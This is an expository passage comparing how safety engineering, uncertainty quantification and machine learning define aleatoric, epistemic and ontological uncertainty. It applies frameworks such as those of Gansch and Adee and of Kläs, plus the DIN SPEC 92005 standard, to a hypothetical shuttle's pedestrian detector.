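Safety engineers take a similar view, since a frozen detector has one miss rate, whatever other detectors training might have produced. The four networks that disagreed about the street performer had an epistemic uncertainty of 0.92 bits, but their average score was 0.5. If the shuttle brakes for any score above 0.1, it brakes for the performer, so this large uncertainty adds nothing to the miss rate.

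Physicists and machine-learning researchers can seem to disagree about which uncertainty can be reduced. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, gives "statistical" as another name for aleatoric and "systematic" as another name for epistemic. Duarte and colleagues note that many physicists will find it backwards to call the statistical part irreducible, because running an experiment for longer shrinks its statistical uncertainty but not its systematic uncertainty. They explain that physicists are thinking of more data from the same experiment, whereas risk assessors are thinking of different data that would improve the model. Sixty thousand more encounters would narrow the uncertainty in the shuttle's miss rate but would not correct the errors of labellers who overlook half-hidden pedestrians. A second team with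 a better view of the street could correct those errors.

The unit matters because the miss rate per frame does not determine the miss rate per encounter. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, an encounter lasts 3 seconds, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 30 frames is 10⁻³⁰. If each miss has a cause that lasts for the whole encounter, such as a low sun, the chance is 10%. Converting a rate per encounter to a rate per hour also requires knowing the amount of foot traffic. The town's limit allows one miss every 50 hours on a route with 20 encounters an hour, and one every 500 hours on a route with 2 encounters an hour.

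### Five cases from the shuttle

The following table applies each field's definitions to five cases. In the uncertainty quantification column, the detector counts as a computational model whose output developers compare with reality. Specialists could defend other entries, especially where the classification depends on the period under study.

| Case | Safety engineering | Uncertainty quantification | Machine learning |
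|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian hidden behind a van | Aleatoric: chance decides which encounters involve a van. Designers can still lower the miss rate. | Aleatoric over many approaches, because people's positions vary. Epistemic for one approach, because the person is either there or not. | Aleatoric: the image lacks the information, and more images of the same kind would not supply it. |
| A wheelchair user absent from the training data | Epistemic: the specification or the tests may have the same gap. Some engineers call it ontological. | Epistemic: developers are using the model outside the conditions in which they validated it. | Epistemic: images of wheelchair users would help. Some researchers call it domain uncertainty. |
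| Inconsistent labels | Epistemic: the labels are evidence, and doubtful labels make the count of misses doubtful. | Aleatoric if labellers err at random, epistemic if they share a bias. | Aleatoric: the label varies for the same image. |
| Unknown road friction | Epistemic: measurement could narrow this parameter of the risk model. | Epistemic for one crossing today, aleatoric for all stops in a year. | Absent from the detector's scores: friction does not affect whether an image shows a pedestrian. |
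| A shift from day to night traffic | Epistemic if nobody knows the new mix of encounters. If engineers know the mix and the miss rate at night, they can recalculate the overall rate. | Epistemic: developers have to extrapolate the model's measured error to darkness. | Epistemic: night images are unfamiliar. The uncertainty score may not rise. |

Inconsistent labels in the training set train the detector to treat certain images as ambiguous, while those in the test set leave the testers unsure how many pedestrians the detector missed. In the earlier example of overlooked pedestrians, three more misses would put the estimated rate above the town's limit.

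*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) also allows uncertainty about friction to be classified either way, depending on whether the value is unknown or varies at random. The detector's scores would not reflect this uncertainty in either case, so a shuttle whose detector identifies every pedestrian with high confidence could still slide over the crossing on wet leaves.

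All three fields can call the shift to night traffic epistemic, yet they are worried about different datasets. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns from well-lit studio photographs of pets and then has to work in poor light with a scratched lens. A mismatch between training data and use makes a classifier worse. In their account, the systematic uncertainty comes from a mismatch between use and the data on which somebody measured its performance. Applied to the shuttle, this can reverse the ranking of two detectors:

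- Developers train one detector only on daylight images, but testers measure it thoroughly at night. Its night images are unfamiliar, so its epistemic uncertainty in the machine-learning sense is high. The town knows its miss rate at night, however bad.
- Developers train the other detector on day and night images, but testers measure it only by day. Its epistemic uncertainty about night images may be low, and it may work very well. The town has no measured miss rate for it at night.

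### The pedestrian behind the van

Suppose 1 in 50 of the vans parked beside the crossing hides somebody who is about to step out. The best possible detector using this camera gives every such image a score of 0.02, and all ensemble members agree. The entropy split then gives 0.14 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and zero epistemic uncertainty. Another million images from the same camera would confirm the 1-in-50 rate but wouldn't show which vans hide somebody.

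In *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) accordingly count occlusion, and missing input variables in general, as aleatoric. They also conclude that if aleatoric uncertainty dominates a problem, the input probably omits something relevant, a practical point that the word "irreducible" tends to obscure.

A system engineer can supply the missing information. Suppose the town mounts a second camera across the street, which detects 99 of every 100 people behind vans, raises no false alarms and reports to the shuttle. When it reports nobody, the probability that somebody is there falls from 0.02 to about 0.0002. On average, the second camera reduces the uncertainty from 0.14 bits to about 0.003 bits, removing roughly 98% of the "irreducible" uncertainty.

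The second camera changes what the shuttle should do. The earlier braking example assigned a loss of 1 unit to a needless stop and 1,000 to failing to brake for a pedestrian. With those losses, a shuttle with one camera should brake at every van, even though 49 of every 50 stops are needless. With the second camera, it can drive past whenever that camera detects nobody. The town could also ban parking near the crossing, or the shuttle could approach more slowly. A slower approach doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether somebody is there, but it gives the shuttle more time to react.

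Testers also have to establish the second camera's detection rate of 99 in 100, and fog might obscure both cameras' views at once. The engineers have replaced aleatoric uncertainty about hidden people with a smaller amount of epistemic uncertainty about a sensor.

The machine-learning classification is correct for a model that predicts labels from one camera's images. It is misleading in a safety case that omits this condition, because a reader may take "irreducible" to mean a risk that the town has to accept. Haußmann and colleagues point out that "aleatoric" covers two kinds of randomness. The first is irreducible by physical law, as standard quantum mechanics holds for radioactive decay, and no richer model would remove it. The second, like the roll of a die, is irreducible only within the chosen model. Uncertainty about the person behind the van is of the second kind.

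### Confident errors

The machine-learning measures show uncertainty about the van that engineers can remove by other means. They show hardly any when the model makes a confident error, although the error adds to the miss rate.

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report that a standard image classifier labelled a pug as a swing with 94.95% confidence and a pelican as a jeweller's loupe with 86.9%. Both photographs come from ImageNet-A, whose makers filtered for images that expose overconfidence, so the examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are. The alternative network that Manchingal and colleagues favour also got both wrong, but it labelled the pug as an Arctic fox with only 32.93% confidence, which a monitor could have treated as a warning. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model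 with 95% confidence in a wrong answer may go unquestioned.

Splitting the entropy cannot reveal a confident error, because the total is low and neither part can exceed it. For the wheelchair user with a score of 0.01, the total was 0.08 bits.

An ensemble's members may also agree where they have hardly any data. In a one-dimensional example from Brando and colleagues, several networks gave nearly the same predictions across a stretch with few training points, because the data on either side made the shape of the curve clear. They conclude that members won't necessarily disagree more where data are sparser. A separate estimate of how common each input is did identify the stretch as sparse.

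The effect on the shuttle's safety case could be large. Suppose that all 8 misses in the 10,000 encounters were wheelchair users, that each had a score of 0.01, and that the recordings include only 10 wheelchair users. The detector then misses 80% of wheelchair users, but its overall miss rate is still 0.0008, within the limit. On a route past a hospital, where 1 pedestrian in 100 might use a wheelchair, the overall miss rate would be 0.008, eight times the limit.

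Checking the scores against observed frequencies might not help. Suppose the testers also recorded 90,000 scenes without pedestrians, and the detector gave each of them a score of 0.01 as well. Of the 90,008 scenes with that score, 8 contain a pedestrian. That is about 0.009%, far below the 1% the score implies, so the detector looks too cautious. But the score gives the probability of a pedestrian given the image, while the town's limit applies to the probability of a miss given a pedestrian.

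A safety engineer would find the problem by sorting the misses by type of pedestrian. This works only because the recordings include some wheelchair users. Without them, the count of misses would be as uninformative about this group as the scores.

### How researchers compare the usage

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistical point of view, reports that researchers in modelling and risk used the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in the 1990s and 2000s to divide total uncertainty into two parts, and that machine-learning researchers adopted them from about 2014. The paper compares the dispute over which uncertainty is reducible to the one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, because what is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

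Wu and colleagues, who include an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, restate the engineering definitions because they expect confusion with the machine-learning ones. Like Roy and Oberkampf, they represent epistemic uncertainty with intervals or sets of values, whereas the entropy split needs a probability distribution over the network's parameters. An engineer who reads that a detector has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.92 bits might therefore expect the figure to describe bounds, when it is an average over assumed probabilities. However, Wu and colleagues note that Bayesian engineers usually do not distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty, and that nuclear safety studies often use probabilities for both.

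Wu and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in physical simulations: input parameters, experimental data, numerical approximation, missing or inaccurate physics, and "code/interpolation". The last arises when engineers replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, often a neural network. Noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable network and randomness in training all contribute to it. Everything that machine-learning researchers divide into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore falls under one of the engineers' five sources. According to Wu and colleagues, most earlier nuclear studies that used such approximations to quantify uncertainty left this source out.

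Haußmann and colleagues classify uncertainty by source, as statistical or systematic, and separately by nature, as aleatoric or epistemic. Statistical uncertainty, in their definition, shrinks as data accumulate, so it can never be aleatoric, and they leave that cell of their table empty. This directly contradicts the usage of Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for whom the two words are synonyms. Other terms conflict as well:

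| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | Hüllermeier and Waegeman: aleatoric uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues: the effect of limited data, always epistemic |
| Systematic uncertainty | Hüllermeier and Waegeman: epistemic uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues: whatever more data of the same kind leave unchanged, including some detector noise |
| Data uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues: aleatoric uncertainty | Brando and colleagues: one of several names for how unfamiliar an input is |
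| Model uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues: epistemic uncertainty in general | Wu and colleagues: missing or inaccurate physics in a simulation |

The safety engineering term "systematic failure" adds to the confusion because it classifies a failure by its cause, regardless of whether anyone can predict the failure.

### Dropping the words or stating the model

One response to these conflicts is to stop using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and name the specific quantity each time, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes for machine learning. Uncertainty quantification already has separate terms for uncertainty from parameters, model structure, numerical error, experiments and interpolation. Duarte and colleagues find these terms finer-grained and less ambiguous than "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

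For machine learning, Haußmann and colleagues offer a similar list by dividing the epistemic part into four. They keep the word "epistemic", and their training variability, data variability and model bias match the three sources of learning error that Delseny and colleagues distinguish. The list adds domain shift and a remedy for each part:

- Training variability comes from random choices in training. More stable training or an ensemble reduces it.
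- Data variability comes from the limited sample. More data, especially informative data, reduce it.
- Model bias comes from the chosen type of network. A larger or different type can reduce it.
- Domain shift is the difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Reducing it usually takes recordings from the new conditions, recalibration or expert knowledge.

Calling all four "epistemic" suggests that the shuttle's developers need more data. That advice is wrong for model bias, and more data from the old conditions would not help with domain shift. But finer names do not make the quantities measurable. Haußmann and colleagues caution that the four parts are not strictly separable in practice, and Wu and colleagues say that the sources of machine-learning uncertainty can usually be measured only together. New names can also clash with old ones, as "data uncertainty" already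 does.

The other response is to keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but always state the model they refer to. This follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the modeller decides which uncertainties belong in each category. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) holds that the distinction is unambiguous only within a model of analysis. Stating the model resolves the dispute over the van, where the uncertainty is aleatoric relative to one camera's images and reducible relative to a street with two cameras. It also resolves the dispute over friction, once developers say whether they are modelling today's crossing or a year of stops. The fields need no new vocabulary for this, because their standards and papers already use both words.

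Stating which model an uncertainty figure is relative to does not reveal when that model is confidently wrong. For the missed wheelchair user, "epistemic uncertainty close to zero, relative to this ensemble of four networks" is accurate but would not have alerted the town to the error. The statement also leaves unclear whether the figure refers to a label or a rate, and to a frame or an encounter. The word "model" is itself ambiguous, since a physicist would take it to mean a simulation and a machine-learning researcher a network.

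Naming the quantity is the better rule for figures in a safety case. An entry such as "epistemic uncertainty: low" could mean that the networks agree, that the testers have many recordings, or that road friction is well known. A usable entry for the shuttle would give the probability that the installed version of the detector misses a pedestrian in one encounter at dusk on the town's route. It would also include the evidence (6 misses in 1,000 encounters in the earlier example) and the fact that more recordings at dusk would make the estimate more precise.

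The words "aleatory" and "epistemic" remain useful when engineers combine components, if they state the model. For the two brake controllers, an analyst who reads "epistemic, relative to a model in which both have the same design" knows to square the failure probabilities before averaging them. The analyst could not learn this from "failure probability 0.00109" alone.

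## Frameworks that propose a common set of categories

Several researchers have proposed categories of uncertainty that safety engineers and machine-learning developers could share. The categories are meant to help engineers deal with what a model leaves out and decide what to do about an uncertainty, because stating the model behind each figure does not help with either. Depending on the proposal, the categories sort gaps in the developers' knowledge, terms in a probability formula, or sources of error that developers can measure separately.

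### Gaps in the developers' models

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020), by two engineers at the car supplier Bosch, attributes uncertainty to shortcomings in the models that an organisation uses to develop a vehicle. The organisation's engineers study the traffic the vehicle will meet, model it, build the vehicle accordingly, and correct the models when they see how the vehicle behaves on the road. Some of these models are documents or simulations, and others exist only in people's heads.

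They explain their three types of uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who records the planets' positions can estimate the probability of finding a planet in each region of space. Aleatoric uncertainty is about where a planet is now, epistemic uncertainty is about the estimated probabilities, and ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the observer has overlooked a third planet.

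Gansch and Adee separate epistemic from ontological uncertainty by asking whether a model is inaccurate or incorrect, and how much new behaviour would surprise the observer. They admit that the boundary is blurred. They suggest conditional entropy, the information about the real system that the model lacks, as a formal measure of surprise. But they also use conditional entropy to characterise epistemic uncertainty, so it cannot separate the two. Analysts also could not calculate it for a part of the world that nobody has noticed.

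Surprise also depends on the person. Suppose one of the shuttle's engineers realises that the specification omits mobility scooters. The gap is then epistemic for her but still ontological for her colleagues. Once she tells them, it is epistemic for everybody, although neither the street nor the detector has changed.

Gansch and Adee combine the three types with four ways of dealing with uncertainty, which they adapt from an older taxonomy of faults:

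| | What engineers do | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoid the uncertainty, through a simpler design or a narrower operational design domain | Keep the shuttle away from the market square |
| Removal | Find gaps, through analysis during development or observation in service | Review recordings of every unexplained stop |
| Tolerance | Build a system that copes with the uncertainty | Add a sensor with an overlapping field of view |
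| Forecasting | Estimate how much uncertainty remains and how much will arise | Argue before release that unforeseen situations are rare enough |

They recommend prevention first, because it makes further measures unnecessary. For ontological uncertainty, they prefer removal during service and think tolerance can hardly cope, since designers can only build in what they know. This view is too pessimistic and hard to reconcile with their own statement that unforeseen scenarios require tolerance. A laser scanner can stop the shuttle for any obstacle without identifying it. Their doubt is better founded for hazards that are not obstacles, such as a police officer's hand signal.

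### A network with a place for the unknown

Gansch and Adee show how the types fit into a safety analysis with a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link uncertain quantities and a table gives the probabilities for each link. The first quantity is the object in front of the camera, and the second is the classifier's output. The developers designed the classifier for cars and pedestrians only, but they suspect that it will meet other things. The network has the following probabilities:

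| Actual object | Output "car" | Output "pedestrian" | "Car" or "pedestrian" | Output "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (probability 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The probabilities of the three kinds of object represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty. The column for "car" or "pedestrian" represents epistemic uncertainty rather than a real output. Its probability belongs to one of the two labels, but the analysts do not know which, as in the Dempster-Shafer treatment of road friction. For a real car, the probability of the output "car" therefore lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

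Suppose the classifier reports "none" although an object is there. The probability of this output is

P("none") = 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

Unknown objects contribute 0.07 of this total, so the probability that the object is unknown is 0.07/0.1105, or about 63%. The probability is about 24% for a car and about 12% for a pedestrian. The inputs are illustrative, but with figures like these, the shuttle could not take "none" to mean that the road is clear.

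Engineers reduce the two kinds of gap in different ways. More tests with cars and pedestrians would show which label the undecided 0.05 belongs to, but would leave the 63% unchanged. To reduce the 63%, engineers have to study what else appears on the street and extend the classifier to recognise it. Suppose they find that six in ten of the unknown objects are cyclists, and they train the classifier to recognise cyclists as reliably as cars. Unknown objects then make up 4% of the total instead of 10%, and the probability that an unknown object is present when the classifier outputs "none" falls from 63% to about 39%.

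The "unknown" row adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, both in the conference paper and in the copy that Gansch and Adee put online, so the table does not account for one in ten encounters with an unknown object. If the missing 0.1 belongs under "none", the 63% rises only to 66%.

The missing 0.1 matters more if it belongs in any other column. Since the classifier's only real outputs are "car", "pedestrian" and "none", the 0.2 in the third column means the classifier mistakes 20% of unknown objects for a car or a pedestrian. Adding the missing 0.1 would raise this share to 30%. In the worst case, 9.9% of the objects the classifier reports as pedestrians would be something unknown, compared with 6.8% for the table as printed.

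### Terms of one formula

Brando and colleagues derive their categories from the detector's data instead of the developers' knowledge. They start with the probability of meeting a new image x* with the label y*, given the training images X and their labels Y:

p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) × ∫ p(M | x*, X, Y) p(y* | x*, X, Y, M) dM

M stands for one possible trained model, and the integral adds up the contributions of all such models. Each of the three probabilities on the right defines a category:

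- Domain uncertainty concerns p(x* | X), which is low if the image is unlike the training images.
- Epistemic uncertainty concerns p(M | x*, X, Y), which spreads over many models if the data do not settle which one is right.
- Aleatoric uncertainty concerns p(y* | x*, X, Y, M), the variation of the label that remains for a given image and a given model.

The formula is the chain rule of probability, plus the assumption that the training labels do not help predict which images will come. It leaves out noise in the input, such as a sensor's measurement error, which Brando and colleagues treat as negligible.

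Developers can use the scheme as a diagnosis. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, the chosen family of models may be too restrictive. If domain uncertainty dominates, conditions have probably changed since training. Brando and colleagues also suggest using the combined probability to decide when a person should intervene, but this single figure hides the diagnosis. Suppose the shuttle's developers sort images into kinds and use each kind's share of the training set as the first factor:

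| Image | Share of training images | Average probability of the predicted label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user, labelled "no pedestrian" | 0.00001 | 0.99 | About 0.00001 |
| Grey smudge at the kerb | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

The two products are nearly equal. The detector needs more training images in the case of the wheelchair user and a better view in the case of the smudge, but the combined figure does not show which remedy applies.

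The integral also averages over the models, so it hides any disagreement between them, as the average score did for the grey smudge and the street performer.

Brando and colleagues call their work a position paper and leave the implementation details for a longer version. Their experiments consist of plots for the earlier one-dimensional example. In another part of the input range, the outputs scatter widely while the networks predict similar medians, so aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. The plots show that the three terms can behave differently, but not that the scheme works for camera images or improves a safety decision.

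Domain uncertainty and Gansch and Adee's ontological uncertainty can each occur without the other, although they may seem alike. A snow-covered street creates domain uncertainty for a detector trained on summer images, but not ontological uncertainty, because every developer knows about snow. If no developer thought of a van with life-size pedestrians painted on its side, the van is a case of ontological uncertainty, even though its image may closely resemble the detector's training images.

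### Sources of error that developers can measure

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes a division that he and A. M. Vollmer had proposed, which sorts uncertainty by its source. The three sources form layers, and each outer layer adds to the uncertainty inside it:

| Source | What developers measure | Example for the shuttle |
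|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The error rate on test data, with a confidence interval | Misses in clear daylight |
| Data quality | The additional errors when the input is poor | Additional misses at dusk or with a dirty lens |
| Scope compliance | The likelihood that the model is operating in the setting it was meant for | The chance that the shuttle has left its planned conditions |

Dividing uncertainty into model fit, data quality and scope compliance gives safety engineers three separate tasks. They can measure model fit with ordinary tests. To assess data quality, they need tests with poor images, which may be hard to collect, so Kläs suggests generating realistic ones by adding bad weather or poor light. To check scope compliance, they need a monitor that runs while the system is in service.

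Kläs also explains why a detector may estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Training tends to discard information about an image's resolution because it does not help the detector recognise the object, but low resolution is a good reason to doubt the result. He therefore considers a separate model for uncertainty, an idea that Kläs and Sembach (2019) developed into an "uncertainty wrapper" around the original model.

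The three sources can be combined into an upper limit on the miss rate. Nobody knows how the detector performs outside its scope, so a cautious engineer assumes that it misses everybody there:

miss probability ≤ P(in scope) × miss rate in scope + P(out of scope) × 1

In the earlier example, the detector missed 2 of 9,000 pedestrians in daylight, a rate of about 0.0002. If the shuttle is within its scope 99% of the time, the limit is still about 0.01, ten times what the town allows. To stay below 0.001, the shuttle would have to be within its scope at least 99.92% of the time, even in daylight. The outermost layer therefore accounts for most of the limit, and it is also the hardest to measure.

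Engineers can monitor known boundaries, such as location or temperature. For boundaries that nobody considered, Kläs proposes novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike those seen before. The scope can also change over time, even in the same place. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a model that had learned the 2016 signs was out of date.

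*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes SafeML, a method that measures how much the inputs a system receives in operation differ from its training data. SafeML collects inputs until there are enough to compare the two distributions, and an operator can step in if the difference exceeds a threshold. The original method did not specify how many inputs to collect or where to set the threshold, but later work supplied a procedure for choosing both.

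Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a trial of the scope compliance estimate with AlexNet, an early image classifier. The researchers prepared 1,500 batches of 50 images, with corruptions that lowered the classifier's accuracy, and fitted a curve relating the statistical difference to performance. At 10 frames a second, the shuttle would need 5 seconds to collect 50 frames, which is longer than the 3-second encounter in the earlier example. The estimate could therefore detect a change in the weather but would arrive too late to help with one unfamiliar pedestrian. Corrupted images also seem to belong under data quality, where Kläs puts resolution, light and focus, so the trial provides little evidence about new places or new kinds of road user.

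Kläs's definition of scope compliance also has a gap. Kläs discusses unrepresentative test data under scope compliance, but the definition does not capture this problem. A wheelchair user on the town's route is within the intended scope, so the likelihood of being in scope can be 100% even if the test data include no wheelchair users.

### Rival meanings of "ontological"

Gansch and Adee use "ontological" for unknown unknowns. In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) use it in almost the opposite sense, for uncertainty that is inherent in the system or its environment and would remain even with complete information. They study software in which several programs based on language models help doctors interpret ultrasound images of the heart. One subtype of ontological uncertainty is aleatoric uncertainty, such as thermal noise in the ultrasound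 signal. The others come from changes that a running system makes to its own structure, and from people and software reacting to each other. They class gaps in knowledge, including the use of a model in conditions it does not suit, as "epistemological".

Zhang and colleagues' second subtype fits their own definition poorly, because someone who knew a system's rules for changing itself, and everything it would encounter, could often predict the changes. They therefore call this subtype irreducible only "operationally", because designers cannot resolve it in advance.

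Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, gives the word a third meaning, doubt about whether an analysis has an adequate "frame", meaning the variables, categories and class of models that the analyst has chosen. This meaning covers Gansch and Adee's omissions and also doubt about whether the analysis measures the right thing. For the shuttle, an engineer might ask whether misses per encounter is the right quantity to limit, since it ignores people who avoid the crossing because the shuttle frightens them. Fauriat stresses that whatever lies outside the frame does not appear in the result at all, not even as wider error bars.

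Fauriat takes responsibility for the article's content and discloses that a language model generated the prose. The article reviews earlier work and argues its case without reporting any experiments.

The three meanings classify the same uncertainties differently:

| Uncertainty | Gansch and Adee | Zhang and colleagues | Fauriat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of road user that nobody has considered | Ontological | Epistemological | Ontological |
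| Random noise in a sensor | Aleatoric | Ontological, subtype aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| How a pedestrian and the shuttle will react to each other, if the model covers it | Aleatoric or epistemic | Ontological | Aleatoric or epistemic |

Fauriat treats "ontological", "model-form", "deep" and "Knightian" uncertainty as essentially the same, but the terms differ more than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues use the terminology differently, and Roy and Oberkampf can measure part of model-form uncertainty by comparing a model's predictions with experiments.

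The conflicting definitions of ontological uncertainty could cause misunderstanding in a safety case. Suppose a supplier claims to have reduced ontological uncertainty to an acceptable level. Gansch and Adee regard such a reduction as a proper goal before release. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it is impossible, and under Fauriat's, the supplier could not establish it by any calculation within its own analysis. Writing "situations that nobody has considered" instead of "ontological uncertainty" would avoid the problem.

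### Whether "unknown" can have a probability

Gansch and Adee give no source for their 10% probability of an unknown object, which they present as part of an illustration. The result depends heavily on it:

| Probability of an unknown object | Probability that a "none" conceals one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% |

Whether anybody can justify such a figure depends on whether the objects are unknown to people too or only to the classifier. If only the classifier fails to recognize them, people can go through the recordings and count the dogs, bicycles and prams. If 1,000 of 10,000 objects are neither cars nor pedestrians, 10% is an ordinary frequency with a margin of error.

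It is harder to estimate how often the shuttle will meet a kind of situation missing from the recordings. A standard statistical method is the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 12 kinds of situation occurred just once in the shuttle's 10,000 encounters, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 0.0012. If the detector missed every pedestrian in such encounters, those misses alone would exceed the town's limit.

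This estimate uses evidence of novelty instead of a guess, but it assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as the test. It also depends on how finely reviewers divide encounters into kinds. The estimate is close to 1 if they treat every combination of coat, umbrella and luggage as a separate kind, because almost every encounter is then new, and close to 0 if they use the single category "person".

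Fauriat's argument applies to this choice, because any procedure for checking whether the categories are adequate needs its own list of things to check, and that list may also be incomplete. Fauriat illustrates the danger with the example of a turkey that grows more confident each morning it is fed and is most confident the day before it is killed for the holiday. The shuttle's estimate could likewise reach its lowest value just before a rental company puts 200 electric scooters on the route.

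The best argument for stating a probability anyway is that the town takes a position just by starting the service: it acts as though unforeseen situations were rare enough. Critics can challenge a written figure more easily than an unspoken assumption. The danger is that other people will use the figure without the assumptions behind it. Fauriat describes engineering projects in which each team treats the previous team's result as a fact, although it was a prediction that depended on assumptions. In a safety case, an invented probability of 0.001 for "unknown" would soon be indistinguishable from a measured failure rate.

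A probability is therefore justified for objects that reviewers can count. It is also justified for new kinds of situation if the safety case lists the kinds and states the assumption that the mix will not change. Nobody can justify a probability for events that would make the list inadequate. For those events, the safety case should describe how the operator will notice them and how quickly the operator can restrict or stop the service.

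### Evidence from practitioners

A common set of categories is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. None of the three proposals includes a test of whether they do. Gansch and Adee present an illustrative network, Brando and colleagues present plots, and Kläs gives an overview of methods. The division by source has at least been used officially. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* reports that the German specification of that name, public since January 2024, includes a practical classification of sources and refers to Kläs and Vollmer's paper for it. This is weak evidence of independent support, since Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification.

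Practitioners have been more closely involved in a taxonomy for self-adaptive robots, which change their own behaviour when conditions change. In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) gave the requirements for four industrial robot projects to ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them about sources of uncertainty, their effects and possible remedies. Eight practitioners, one senior and one junior from each project, then rated the answers.

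The practitioners agreed with between 63% and 88% of a model's answers, depending on the project and the model. They also said some answers included realistic uncertainties they had not considered. A language model may therefore help with Gansch and Adee's "removal" by turning unknown gaps into known ones. The study did not count the new uncertainties the models found or check whether those uncertainties mattered later.

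These percentages measure participants' agreement with a language model, not with each other. They also partly reflect what each participant knew. Some worked only in development, others only in testing or operation, and they disagreed or stayed neutral when an answer concerned a phase outside their experience.

*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) builds the taxonomy, UncerTax, from those answers and a survey of practitioners. UncerTax describes each uncertainty along 12 dimensions, such as its stage in the robot's life, its severity and whether it spreads to other components. Its "type" dimension allows only "aleatory" and "epistemic", so the taxonomy has no separate category for unknown unknowns.

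Sixteen practitioners then tried a tool that uses the taxonomy to question a language model. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated structured prompts 4.25 on average and refining answers with the taxonomy 3.38, the lowest average of any feature. Some participants found it hard to pick the relevant elements, and the language model sometimes explained the taxonomy instead of improving its answer. The ratings measure how useful people found the tool, not whether two people would classify the same uncertainty the same way.

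Some entries suggest that they might not. Sartaj and colleagues classify a sensor's data-sheet tolerance of ±0.5 mm as epistemic but "component variations" as aleatoric. Yet such a tolerance commonly describes how much individual components vary. The epistemic label is defensible for one installed sensor and the aleatoric label for all sensors from the production line, but the taxonomy does not require the analyst to specify which is meant.

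A proper test would have several engineers classify the same uncertainties independently and would account for agreement by chance. In the part of UncerTax that covers ways of identifying uncertainty, 7 of the 9 entries are epistemic, so two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 65% of the time.

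## Standards for the vocabulary of uncertainty

Engineers are more likely to classify an uncertainty the same way if they share definitions. Since the start of 2024, standards bodies have published four documents that could help with this for learned components, and they are preparing others. So far, none of them requires safety assessors and machine-learning engineers to use the same words in the same sense.

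### The German specification

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as DIN SPEC 92005, is a free 46-page document on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. DIN is Germany's national standards body, but a consortium of outside experts wrote the text. The engineering company IABG initiated it, according to Kulaga's *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full DIN standard because it does not require agreement among all interested parties.

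DIN's document has six pages of terms and definitions, followed by an "ontology" that shows how the concepts relate. The main text sorts uncertainty by source, in layers, much as Kläs does. A one-page annex gives an overview of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. DIN marks this annex as informative, so it imposes no requirements.

In an article separate from the specification, Kulaga of IABG lists a poor choice of architecture as a cause of epistemic uncertainty but also writes that more training data can remove such uncertainty. These claims conflict because more data cannot correct a network that is too small for its task. Kulaga concedes that the border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is often ambiguous.

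DIN's authors borrowed from several fields. DIN lists ten documents to which the specification refers, including:

- ISO 3534-1, a vocabulary of statistics;
- the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, the source of the Type A and Type B evaluations;
- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices;
- ISO/IEC 22989, on the concepts and terminology of artificial intelligence.

The list contains neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262, the standards from which an assessor of the shuttle would take most of the vocabulary.

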